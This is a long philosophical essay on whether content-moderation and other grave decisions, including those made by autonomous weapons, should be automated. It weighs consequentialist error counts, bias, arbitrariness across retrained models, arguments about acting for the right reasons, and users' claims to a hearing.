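Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, cautions that moral reasoning, unlike probability and strategic reasoning, has no widely accepted mathematical framework. Software may therefore have to learn from human moral decisions, which are imperfect. He nevertheless gives seven reasons for automation, without claiming that they outweigh the drawbacks.

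Five of them are reasons to think that software might sometimes decide better than people:

- **Speed.** A self-driving car that must either brake or swerve has no time to hand control to a passenger.
- **Complex optimisation.** In kidney exchanges, software matches donors with patients, and there are too many possible combinations for a committee to compare.
- **Better predictions.** A program may have better "intuitions" than doctors about what a new drug will do, even if it can't explain them.
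- **Transparency of process.** Auditors can test a fixed system on many inputs, and nobody can bribe it.
- **Human weakness.** People make poor moral decisions when they are drunk, tired or personally involved.

The other two, scale and cost, can favour software even when people would decide better. Nobody could review every choice about whether to show a particular user a sensitive advert. On a government health hotline, a trained person might serve callers better, but using software could save the government money to spend on preventing disease.

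In content removal, speed matters most when someone broadcasts a killing live, and human weakness matters when moderators are tired at the end of a long shift. Complex optimisation is less relevant than in kidney allocation, because whether one post should stay up seldom depends on what happens to another. Scale and cost matter in almost everything a large platform does.

The reason for automating a decision also affects which safeguards are possible. Conitzer points out that when the reason is speed, nobody can review the decision in time, so there is no built-in limit to how bad the results may be. When the reason is scale or cost, people can regularly review a sample of decisions, and a larger sample where the stakes are higher. A platform that automates to save money therefore can't claim it had no time for review.

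### A million flagged posts

An invented example shows how a consequentialist might compare the two deciders. Suppose a platform has flagged 1,000,000 posts, of which 100,000 break its rule. Leaving up a post that breaks the rule does 1 unit of harm, and removing a permitted post does 2.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 15,000 (15%) | 8,000 (8%) |
| Permitted posts removed | 27,000 (3%) | 18,000 (2%) |
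| Total cost | 69,000 | 44,000 |

The machine makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so its outcomes are better however the two kinds are weighted. With these weights, the difference is 25,000, or 0.025 per post. Having people decide every case is worthwhile only if human decision-making is in itself worth at least 0.025 per post, which equals the harm of one missed rule-breaking post for every 40 decisions.

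Someone who takes the agent requirement as a pro tanto reason might say that having a person decide is worth nothing for spam but far more than 0.025 for the air-strike footage. Suppose 20,000 of the posts call for moral weighing. If people decided only those, and both deciders made mistakes at their usual rates, there would be 500 extra mistakes instead of 25,000. The example is therefore a strong objection to having people decide everything, but a much weaker one to reserving the hard cases for them.

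A consequentialist can count users' trust, moderators' skills and the value of having someone to blame towards the 0.025, but not any value a human decision has regardless of its effects.

### When the mistakes fall on one group

Suppose 45,000 of the 900,000 permitted posts are in one dialect, and these include 12,000 of the machine's 18,000 wrongful removals. The machine then removes 26.7% of the permitted posts in that dialect and only 0.7% of the others. Its total for all errors is still 44,000, so on a simple count it remains the better decider.

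The size of this gap is invented, but researchers have found similar patterns. *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection* (Behrensen, 2023) cites evidence that detection systems discriminate against speakers of African American English who use reclaimed slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes how well an algorithm does its task from whether it is fair, which some people think depends on how it treats one group compared with another.

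A consequentialist can reply that the simple count left out some of the harm. People who keep losing permitted posts may stop posting, and their neighbours may lose a source of news. Suppose human mistakes are spread evenly, so human deciders wrongly remove 1,350 of the dialect posts. If each wrongful removal of a dialect post counts as *c* units of harm instead of 2, the machine's total is 20,000 + 12,000*c* and the human total is 66,300 + 1,350*c*. Humans are the better deciders if *c* is above about 4.3.

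Combining people and the machine could do better than either alone. Suppose 5,000 of the rule-breaking posts are in the dialect, and the machine misses the same share of these as of other rule-breaking posts. If people decide all 50,000 dialect posts and the machine decides the rest, there are 8,350 misses and 7,350 wrongful removals. Even with the original weighting of the two errors, the total falls to 23,050, about half the total for the machine alone. But the platform would need a reliable way to recognise the dialect.

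Some people will say that the dialect's speakers have a right to equal treatment even if that makes the overall outcome worse. Consequentialists can accept much of this by counting equality as part of what makes an outcome good. Either way, the objection doesn't show that the decision requires a morally autonomous agent. Human moderators may also be prejudiced against a dialect, and if they were worse than the machine, concern for equality would be a reason to use the machine.

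### Better detection and censorship

Behrensen argues that the obvious remedy, improving the software, creates a dilemma. Detection systems often lack local knowledge. In Kenya, for example, political allegiance is closely tied to ethnicity, so it is hard to separate attacks on an ethnic group from criticism of a party. Platforms could hire people who know the local politics and language to label posts, and the software might eventually recognise implied insults and the coded expressions racists use to avoid detection.

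Dissidents also use coded language, so software that recognises disguised racist messages could help a government find disguised messages from protesters in Iran or China. Autocratic governments already describe criticism as support for terrorism, and a platform's owner might describe it as abuse. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve detection and to tolerate its flaws, because the flaws leave some room for resistance.

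Even a well-meaning company may face pressure to use a better tool more widely. The Berkman Klein Center's *More content moderation not always better* (2021) quotes "Can moderate implies ought to moderate" as the legal scholar evelyn douek's description of this attitude.

A consequentialist can account for this objection by counting what other people will do with the software as well as what the platform will do. The answer may depend on the improvement, since teaching a system to leave reclaimed slurs alone gives a censor little help, but teaching it to decipher coded speech might help a great deal. It also matters whether the censor could easily build the same tool. Because these things are hard to estimate, a consequentialist will be uncertain which option is right, but won't face a dilemma in which every option is wrong.

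The danger would remain even if software only recommended removals and people made every decision, because a censor could use the recommendations. Behrensen's argument is therefore about what society should build, and it isn't a reason to prefer human deciders to automated ones.

### What accuracy means when people disagree

The invented example assumed that exactly 100,000 posts broke the rule, which ignores the disagreement among labellers that Feerst described. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) uses a dataset in which several people judged whether each post was offensive, and they all agreed on only 42% of the posts. If three out of five labellers call a post offensive, researchers who go by the majority will count software as wrong when it agrees with the other two, so accuracy on such posts measures only how often the software agrees with most of the labellers.

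Majumdar and colleagues show that a lot can depend on how researchers summarise accuracy. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves and compared several models with Bluesky's existing system, which combines software and human moderators. Their main measure was F<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22.

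But Gemini may be the worse choice, despite scoring nearly three times as high as Bluesky's system. About 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, while Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none. If a miss and a wrongful flag are equally bad, the systems tie at about 24 mistakes each. If a wrongful flag counts double, as in the invented example, Gemini's total rises to about 39 and Bluesky's stays at 24. Which system is better therefore depends on a moral judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

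Two models can also have the same score but disagree about particular posts. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 both scored 0.92. Some of their disagreements were only about whether to call a post sexual or pornographic, but others were about whether a rude post broke the rules at all. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each case. Their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the rude posts, they agreed on the better decision 40% of the time.

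A consequentialist can say that labels were only a stand-in for what happens to people, which is what matters. On this view, whether it was right to remove the air-strike footage depends on whether the removal protected survivors and whether it deprived investigators of evidence, not on how five labellers would vote. This is a good reply in theory, but platforms publish error rates, not the effects of their removals on survivors or investigators. Until someone measures those effects, the claim that software produces better outcomes in hard cases will often mean only that it agrees with a chosen group of labellers.

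### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some disagreement between systems comes from their design. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences about different groups. Average hatefulness scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Mistral's service and the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. A platform could have a reason to prefer one approach, and the researchers didn't show that the systems were equally accurate.

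In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) looked at disagreement that has no such reason behind it. They took a language model designed to detect toxic text and trained it 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's initial settings and the order in which it processes the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a publicly available model, leaving 35 of about equal quality. They repeated the experiment with a second model, training it 20 times and keeping 16 versions.

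| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions kept | 35 | 16 |
| Posts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Posts on which an average pair disagreed | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The researchers compare the 34% figure to a judge who tosses a coin in a third of cases. This exaggerates the problem, because a post counts towards the 34% even if only one of the 35 versions classifies it differently. The 8.3% figure is more useful to a platform, since it means that retraining the model with a new seed would change about one decision in 12. Even that may overstate the rate for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose difficult test sets. On three of the four, the publicly available model was right only 58% to 68% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain all the disagreement, though, since versions sometimes differed on sentences that every human labeller had labelled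 the same way.

If two versions are equally accurate and disagree about 8.3% of posts, each must be right on half of those. Switching from one to the other therefore corrects mistakes on about 4% of posts and introduces as many on others, so different users lose their posts.

Later research in other fields suggests that the problem varies greatly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of reoffending predictions, concludes that even when many equally good models exist, their disagreement may be much less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that the models agreed more often on cases where their expected accuracy was higher. A consequentialist could therefore suggest that a platform run several versions of its software and send a post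 to a person when the versions disagree, since the software is most likely to be wrong about those posts.

People disagree about whether the remaining arbitrariness wrongs anyone. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are not of moral concern except in special circumstances. In Hellman's summary, one such circumstance is when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, are used in many places, which can arbitrarily exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. If one platform closes a trader's account by mistake, the trader can move to another, unless every platform uses the same classifier. A consequentialist can accept this exception, because exclusion from every platform does the trader much more harm than exclusion from one.

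Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them individually. The best decider for one organisation therefore isn't always the best for everyone. The paper is mainly about screening applicants for jobs and loans. Platforms don't compete for a limited supply of good posts the way employers compete for good applicants, so the result may not apply to content removal.

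Gomez and colleagues also claim that deciding at random violates procedural justice even when the result is legally correct, which a consequentialist can't accept. Suppose two versions of a classifier are equally good in every respect, including how their mistakes are spread, but only one would remove the air-strike footage. The platform chooses between them at random and ends up with the one that removes it. A consequentialist sees nothing wrong with this unless the random choice has some bad effect, such as making users angry. The person who posted the footage may still object that it was removed because of a random number rather than anything about the footage.

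That objection would support requiring a moral agent only if people were less arbitrary than automated systems. If a moderator removes the footage at the end of a shift but would have left it up in the morning, the user has no better reason for the removal than if a random seed had determined it.

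## Whether the decider must act for the right reasons

A tired moderator's decision may be as arbitrary as one set by a random seed, but she can also remove the air-strike footage because it endangers survivors. If a classifier removes the same footage because a score crossed a threshold, the survivors are just as safe, and only the reason for the removal differs. Some philosophers think this difference counts against giving grave decisions to machines, even machines that decide as well as people.

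### Doing right and deserving credit for it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat. If he does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. He hasn't wronged his customers, but his honesty earns him no moral credit, which philosophers call moral worth. On the usual reading, Kant reserved moral worth for people who do the right thing because it is right.

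In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits argues instead that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the same reasons that make it right. Suppose the footage ought to come down because it endangers survivors. A reviewer's decision to remove it has moral worth if she is trying to protect them, even if she never thinks about duty, but not if she is trying to meet a quota. The philosopher Fearnley quotes a very similar condition from Nomy Arpaly, whose best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong, and Arpaly gives him credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being.

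Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe these as the two main camps in a continuing controversy. The disagreement matters for machines because a decider with no concept of rightness can never do anything morally worthy if Kant is right, but might if Markovits is right, provided it can act for a reason at all.

Fearnley thinks that Markovits's kind of theory works better if it also takes account of what would have happened in other circumstances. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, might cheat a traveller who will never come back. Customers therefore have a practical interest in his motives, even if all they want is a fair price.

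### The argument against autonomous weapons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the idea of acting for the right reasons to argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Critics such as Human Rights Watch had argued that these weapons would confuse civilians with soldiers. Better software might solve that problem, so Purves and colleagues looked for an objection that would hold however accurate the weapons became. They also argued that nobody can put moral judgment into rules for a machine to follow, but their argument about reasons doesn't depend on that claim.

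1. Whoever makes a decision about life and death should make it for the right reasons.
2. Machines cannot act for reasons, right or wrong.
3. So there is a pro tanto reason against letting machines make such decisions, even if they would decide as well as people.

Premise 1 extends a rule from just war theory, the body of thought about when and how states may fight. The theory traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention. A government that repels an invasion only as a pretext for seizing an oilfield breaks this rule, even though it has a just cause. Purves and colleagues think that soldiers must meet the same standard each time they kill.

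Purves and colleagues support this with the case of a racist soldier who has long wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring state made up mostly of that group invades his country, he eagerly joins the army and kills many enemy soldiers. He spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules of war allow, but he kills out of hatred. They think his motive makes his killings morally worse and gives the state a reason not to send him. In a variation, the government deploys racist soldiers as official policy, which makes it harder to dismiss their motives as a private matter.

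Because a machine hates nobody, Purves and colleagues add the case of a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. This man takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the same just war, perhaps because he loves following orders, and keeps to the same rules. He is effective because the harm he causes doesn't move him. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who objects to sending him should object to sending a machine. They think that although some sociopaths will get into any army, it would be much worse for a state to recruit them in large numbers on purpose, as it would in effect do by adopting autonomous weapons.

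Purves and colleagues argue that machines can't act for reasons, drawing on the leading theories of what acting for a reason involves. On one theory, a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, leads her to act. On another, she has to take some fact as counting in favour of the act, which requires something like a belief about reasons, or at least that the fact strikes her as important. Purves and colleagues think that artificial intelligence has none of these attitudes, so on their view a classifier whose score causes a removal has no reason for removing anything.

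### Landmines and driverless cars

An argument this general might rule out too much. A traditional landmine kills for no reason, but Purves and colleagues don't think their objection applies to it, because the mine doesn't choose whom to kill. An autonomous mine that recognised soldiers and spared children would choose, but not for the right reasons. The objection would therefore apply to the autonomous mine but not to the cruder one. They accept this odd result, but add that the autonomous mine could still be the better weapon overall, since traditional mines often kill civilians.

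Content removal produces the same oddity. Because a language model comes closer than a keyword filter to deciding in Moor's broad sense, replacing the filter with the model would raise a new moral objection, even if the model kept thousands of posts that the filter would have deleted by mistake. It is hard to see who would be wronged. A comedian whose joke stays up only because the model can recognise irony has no complaint. A defender could say that the filter was already open to the same objection, because nobody considered each post, but then the objection applies to traditional landmines too.

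Driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions when a crash is unavoidable. Purves and colleagues argue that cars have a peaceful purpose and seldom have to choose whom to endanger, whereas autonomous weapons exist to kill and would do so continually. Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of non-combatants, and by that measure weapons differ less from cars. This reply misses the point of the racist soldier example, in which the soldier kills only legitimate targets but for the wrong reasons. Dombrovszki is more convincing about purpose, because a state fighting a just war may deploy autonomous weapons to protect civilians and bring peace sooner.

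Purves and colleagues don't insist on the distinction. They say people should set "a high bar" for any artificial intelligence that could make morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. But they don't call for an absolute ban. If autonomous weapons made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers, that could outweigh the objection, though in their view the objection would always remain.

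In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) contends that there is very good reason to think the argument unsound. He takes its conclusion to be that deploying the weapons is impermissible even if they decide just as well as people. This is stronger than the claim that there is a pro tanto reason against deploying them, because other considerations might outweigh such a reason. A critic could therefore reject the stronger conclusion and accept the weaker one. But if the argument is unsound because one of its premises is false, it doesn't support the weaker conclusion either.

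### Permissible acts and bad motives

Kant's shopkeeper raises a difficulty for premise 1. His motive deprives him of credit, but nobody thinks he should have refused to serve the child. In *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, Wood (2018) similarly objects that Purves and colleagues mistake what makes an agent good for what makes an act good. He thinks the racist soldier's reasons make no difference in principle to the morality of his actions. They matter only because people's reasons affect how they act, and a soldier who hates the enemy is more likely to shoot prisoners.

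Wood also concludes that the morality of actions in war is fundamentally about outcomes, but one can accept his distinction without accepting that conclusion. Many philosophers who believe in rights and duties also deny that an agent's intention affects whether an act is permissible. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), most moral philosophers accepted that intention could affect permissibility until about forty years earlier. They usually expressed the idea through the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of achieving something good when they may not cause it as a means to the same end (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the doctrine to oppose Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman (*Scanlon on Intentions*, Pomona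 College course notes, 2019). It allowed her to condemn the bombing of cities without condemning all war.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and James Rachels reject the idea that intentions affect permissibility. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) summarises their objection that an act's permissibility would then depend on the character of whoever does it, with absurd results. Suppose a moderator asks her supervisor whether she may remove the air-strike footage. The supervisor should consider the rule, the evidence in the footage and the danger to survivors. It would be absurd for the supervisor to reply that it depends on whether the moderator dislikes the man who posted it.

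T. M. Scanlon also finds it odd to tell someone who is deciding what to do that an act's permissibility depends on her intention in doing it. He rejects double effect in *Moral Dimensions*, which Lillehammer (2010) reviews in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. Scanlon can still explain why motives seem so important because, as Wołk sets out, he distinguishes permissibility from meaning and blame. Whether an act is permissible depends on whether one can justify it to others. Its meaning is what it expresses about the agent's moral concern, and blame concerns when moral criticism is warranted. A reviewer who removes dangerous footage out of spite could be acting permissibly and still express contempt for the user and deserve blame.

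Double effect still has defenders. FitzPatrick thinks that Thomson and Rachels misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine, and he restates it to avoid their objection by distinguishing kinds of act from particular acts. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends it by arguing that permissibility depends partly on how an act forms the agent's character. But neither defence helps Purves and colleagues much. Double effect restricts what a decider may aim at, and a machine with no aims cannot violate that restriction. A machine also has no character for its decisions to corrupt, though those decisions could corrupt the characters of the people who rely on it.

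Purves and colleagues' better reply is that motives can affect the value of an act as well as the credit the agent deserves. They borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The two acts differ in value, although the spiteful one may still be permissible. The example therefore supports a weaker version of premise 1, on which a decision is better in one respect if the decider makes it for the right reasons.

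This version is enough to give a pro tanto reason, because choosing a decider is different from judging an act. If two reviewers are equally accurate, a platform may have some reason to prefer the one who cares about the survivors, even though the other would do nothing impermissible. A commander may also have some reason to send a decent soldier instead of the racist one. It doesn't follow that either should prefer a person to a machine.

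### Bad reasons and no reasons

Unlike the racist soldier, who kills for a bad reason, a machine has no reason for what it does. An avalanche that buries a village has no reason for doing so either, and it does nothing wrong. The same is true of a thermostat that turns off the heating while an ill man is asleep. The sociopathic soldier is more like a machine, but he is a person, and people, unlike thermostats, ought to care whether they hurt others.

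Purves and colleagues can answer that the wrong lies in deploying the machine. If a hospital let a thermostat decide which patients to keep warm, the hospital would be doing something wrong, even though the thermostat wouldn't. That seems correct, but mainly because a thermostat can't tell who is ill, so patients would suffer. If it could identify the patients who needed warmth as reliably as a good nurse, most people would probably stop objecting. The example therefore doesn't support the argument, which needs an objection that remains even when the machine chooses well.

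The sociopathic soldier raises a similar doubt. In the story he always follows the rules, but it is hard to forget that a real man who doesn't care about hurting people might do so once nobody is giving him orders. If this risk explains the reluctance to send him, Wood can account for that reluctance without premise 1. A test of the premise itself would require a sociopath who was certain to behave as well as a decent soldier for the rest of his life, and people's intuitions about someone so unusual are weak evidence.

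*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses the difference between bad reasons and no reasons to argue in favour of machines. Real soldiers sometimes kill for the wrong reasons, which a machine cannot do. The paper concludes that, if reasons are all that matters, deploying machines is worse than deploying ideal troops but better than deploying ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons.

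This conclusion depends on how much worse it is to decide for a bad reason than for no reason. Suppose a bad reason makes a decision worse by *w*, having no reason makes it worse by *n*, and people act for bad reasons with probability *p* and for the right reasons otherwise. Considering only reasons, people are the better deciders if *pw* is less than *n*. If reviewers decide out of spite or prejudice one time in ten, the machine is preferable only if a bad reason is more than ten times as bad as none. But anyone who thinks a machine's lack of reasons is no more a moral fault than an avalanche's will set *n* at zero, and then even one spiteful decision in a thousand counts in favour of the machine.

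Premise 2 is also open to challenge. The weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind could not diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass for human in conversation. Language models can now do much of this, so the premise has to hold for a far wider range of machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to distinguish friend from foe as soldiers do and respond appropriately when people blamed it for mistakes. That might look like appreciating reasons, but a machine could perhaps do both without having anything like a desire or belief. If a future machine did act for the right reasons, the argument would not count against using it.

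### The reasons of the people behind the machine

The people who deploy a machine have reasons for doing so, even if the machine has none of its own. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, a munition that searches a limited area for enemy radars. Such weapons aren't morally autonomous, and they take their goals from people. Dombrovszki similarly points out that commanders bear responsibility for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He adds that developers intend these weapons to lack a moral sense so that they follow directions precisely.

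The developers' intention is a poor answer to the objection, since a state might also choose the sociopathic soldier for his obedience. The point about commanders is stronger. Suppose a platform's policy team bans close shots of identifiable survivors to protect them. When software removes a video that plainly breaks the rule, the team's reason explains the removal. Similarly, if parents set a bedtime because their son needs sleep, their reason still applies when a babysitter turns off the light while thinking about something else.

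But the babysitter can't work out from the parents' reason what to do if the boy wakes up with a fever. A policy team may likewise have good reasons for protecting survivors and for exempting evidence of abuses without having considered footage that involves both. In that case nobody has weighed the danger against the value of the evidence, and the team's good intentions don't replace that weighing. So pointing to the reasons of the people behind the machine is a good answer when a decision applies a clear rule, but a much weaker one when the decider has to do some of the weighing.

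Those people may also have bad reasons. A platform might write a rule against graphic footage to please a government that wants to hide its air strikes, and the software would serve that purpose without spite or hesitation. Purves and colleagues argue that intentions still matter when someone acts in an official capacity, since people care why a police officer on duty acts as she does. The intentions of a company's policy team matter too, whether it relies on moderators or software.

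### Spite, pay and software

Suppose again that removing the air-strike footage is the right decision because it protects survivors. One reviewer recognises the user's name, remembers an old quarrel and removes the footage to hurt him. Another cares about neither the user nor the survivors and removes it to keep her job. On another platform, an automated system removes it after correctly classifying it as a danger to the people shown.

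If the platform discovers the first reviewer's motive, it should discipline her and check her other decisions. But it shouldn't restore the footage, because that would endanger the survivors to correct her attitude. The removal was permissible even though she deserves blame for her motive. Courts can be stricter about bias, and may order a new trial without asking whether the biased judge reached the right verdict. The platform could similarly ask someone else to review the footage. That would be a sensible precaution against bad motives, but it isn't a reason to avoid a decider that has no motives.

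The reviewer who works for pay resembles Kant's shopkeeper, but her motive for doing the job may differ from her reason for a particular decision. A surgeon may operate only for the money and still choose the left knee because it is the injured one. Likewise, the reviewer may choose removal over a warning screen because the footage shows survivors' faces. She may not deserve much credit, but she is responding to the consideration that makes removal right. That is probably the most premise 1 can require of an employee who makes hundreds of decisions a day.

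If a human reviewer removes whatever her screen highlights so that she can meet a quota, she isn't responding to the reasons for removing it. Employing her instead of software then doesn't make the platform's decisions any more responsive to reasons. Anyone who wants human reviewers because they can act for the right reasons should also want them to have enough time and information to do so.

If premise 2 is true, the system earns no moral credit. But on Markovits's account neither does the spiteful reviewer, and the differences between them mostly favour the system. The reviewer might also remove the user's harmless posts, or leave up a dangerous post by a friend. The system has no friends or enemies, though it may have learned a bias against a whole group. A consequentialist can therefore object to the spiteful reviewer without accepting premise 1, and can judge the system by how it treats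 other posts.

### Decisions less grave than killing

Premise 1 concerns life and death, and removing a post is rarely that serious, but it would be arbitrary if the decider's reasons mattered in killing and nowhere else. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, observe that the morally important decisions people will hand over to machines include how to distribute benefits and burdens. Removing the footage does this on a small scale, since the user loses an audience and the survivors gain some safety. If the right reasons have any value in such decisions, they presumably have less than in decisions about killing, and in a task as trivial as giving correct change, nobody minds that a cash register doesn't care about the customer.

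Content removal is also closer to weapons than to cars in one of the respects that Purves and colleagues used to distinguish the two. Removal systems exist to take posts down and do so continually, just as autonomous weapons would exist to kill and would do so continually. Yet most automated removals, such as those of spam, require no moral weighing, so acting for the right reasons would add little. The argument applies at most to the small share of posts that require weighing, such as the air-strike footage and the comedian's advert.

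Even for these posts, a human decision has this value only if the reviewer acts for the right reasons. In the invented example with a million flagged posts, having people decide was worthwhile only if each human decision had a value of at least 0.025 in itself. If reviewers act for the right reasons in 40% of their decisions, and the others have no special value, each decision made for the right reasons must be worth at least 0.0625. At that value, 16 such decisions equal the harm of one missed rule-breaking post. If some of the other decisions are spiteful, the required value is higher.

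The harm to reviewers matters too. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that neither a machine nor a sociopath suffers the psychological harm that difficult moral choices can cause, but they don't think this makes either preferable to ordinary soldiers. They think society should instead take more care to employ only soldiers who can reasonably bear such choices. This answer is reasonable when the decision is whether to kill someone, but less persuasive when it is whether a video stays up, because having a person decide brings less benefit and moderators, like the contractors in Kenya, may still develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

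The argument therefore provides at most a modest reason for having people make the hard decisions, and a clear advantage in accuracy or in sparing reviewers could outweigh it. It also gives the user little basis for complaint. Moral worth is a credit to the decider, and a user whose footage was rightly removed has no obvious claim that someone should have earned credit for removing it. Two of the three philosophers behind the argument have since looked for other grounds. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human being kills a combatant. To show that it matters to the user whether a machine or a person removed the footage, a defender of the agent requirement needs to identify something the platform owes the user that only a person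 can provide.

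## What is owed to the person whose post is removed

Only a person may be able to give the user a hearing. Suppose the user who posted the air-strike footage tells the platform that the survivors in it are his cousins and that they asked him to publish it. He is giving the platform information, but he is also complaining that it wronged him, and he expects somebody to consider the complaint and answer it.

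A deontologist can turn this expectation into an argument for the agent requirement.

1. A platform should respect its users as moral agents, who can understand moral reasons and offer their own.
2. Respecting a moral agent while deciding against her means giving her the reasons for the decision and hearing hers.
3. Only another moral agent can do this.
4. So a moral agent must take part in the decision.

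Unlike the argument about acting for the right reasons, this one gives the user grounds for complaint even when the removal was correct. Its third step is more plausible for hearing reasons than for giving them. A printed parking notice can give the council's reasons, but nobody hears the reasons the public leaves in a suggestion box until someone reads them.

### Removal as punishment

Sewell (2023) applies this kind of argument to platforms in *Should Social Media Companies Use Artificial Intelligence to Automate Content Moderation*, a student essay that received an honourable mention in Oxford's Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics. Sewell argues that removing a post is a form of punishment, and that a platform should therefore treat users with the respect a court owes a defendant.

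Sewell relies on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, which has five elements. Punishment has unpleasant consequences, it is for breaking a rule, it falls on the offender for his offence, someone else imposes it intentionally, and that person has authority under the system whose rules were broken. Sewell thinks content removal has all five. The user loses a post or some of the platform's features for breaking its guidelines, and the company has authorized its moderators to impose this.

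Punishing someone respectfully involves explaining why the act was wrong and why the response is just, so Sewell thinks a platform should explain both to the user. It should also allow an appeal to a human moderator, because a moral agent gives reasons as well as receiving them. The platform should publish clear, stable rules in advance and enforce them as written. Otherwise the user is a little like a slave whose kind master may allow many options but can take them away at will.

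Sewell's version of Hart's definition of punishment omits that Hart wrote about legal rules and treated punishment in families and schools as a secondary case. This does little damage to the analogy, since a platform could be a secondary case too. But Hart also required that "human beings other than the offender" administer the punishment, and Sewell replaces this phrase with "another". On Hart's wording, a removal by software counts as punishment only if the people who deployed the software administer it.

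A more serious weakness of the analogy is that many removals aren't a response to wrongdoing. If a platform takes down the footage because it endangers survivors, the user may have done nothing blameworthy. The platform is then more like a fire officer who closes a theatre because the exits are blocked. Closing an account after repeated violations is much closer to punishment. So is labelling a post as hate speech, because the label accuses its author of wrongdoing.

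Sewell's requirements can be justified without the analogy. Even if the theatre's owner has broken no rule, the fire officer should tell her why he is closing it and listen if she says that her staff cleared the exits an hour ago. He owes her this because he is using his power to set back her interests and claims to be justified in doing so. The same is true of a platform that removes a post to prevent harm. On this basis, what the platform owes depends on how much the user stands to lose, so it owes the seller of fake sunglasses only a limited hearing.

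### Who should bear the cost of imperfect systems

Sewell doesn't think platforms meet his standards. Users often can't find out which criteria the software applied, few get a hearing from the Oversight Board, and removals surprise many of them. But he concludes that platforms are permitted, and perhaps obliged, to use automated systems.

Sewell's main reason is that platforms have more important duties. Like Howard, he thinks that a platform becomes complicit in terrorist propaganda or child exploitation if it lets users post it. He also thinks that executives have a duty to make money for the company's owners. He argues that platforms can meet neither duty without automation, because a large platform has too many posts for people to review. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie has suggested that a platform too big to moderate properly should stop growing. Sewell replies that this would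 be unfair to the owners.

A platform's duty to its owners is a weak reason for refusing to hear users' complaints. Sewell takes this duty from the economist Milton Friedman, but Friedman said that executives should make money while obeying the law and conforming to ethical custom. If decency requires a platform to hear its users' complaints, the owners can't excuse it from doing so. The duty to protect people is a much stronger consideration. It can justify removing a threat automatically within seconds, but it doesn't justify refusing an appeal, because the post can stay down while somebody considers what the user has to say.

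Sewell also argues that if an imperfect system has to burden somebody, it should be the user whose post the platform moderates, since the problem would not have arisen "if they had not done wrong". This is reasonable for someone who posts a threat, but not for users whom the system flags by mistake. Sewell overlooks them because he assumes that every moderated post is a legitimate target. In the invented example with a million flagged posts, the machine removed 92,000 posts that broke the rule and 18,000 that didn't. About 16% of the removals therefore affected people who had done nothing to warrant them, and Sewell's principle doesn't justify placing the burden on those people.

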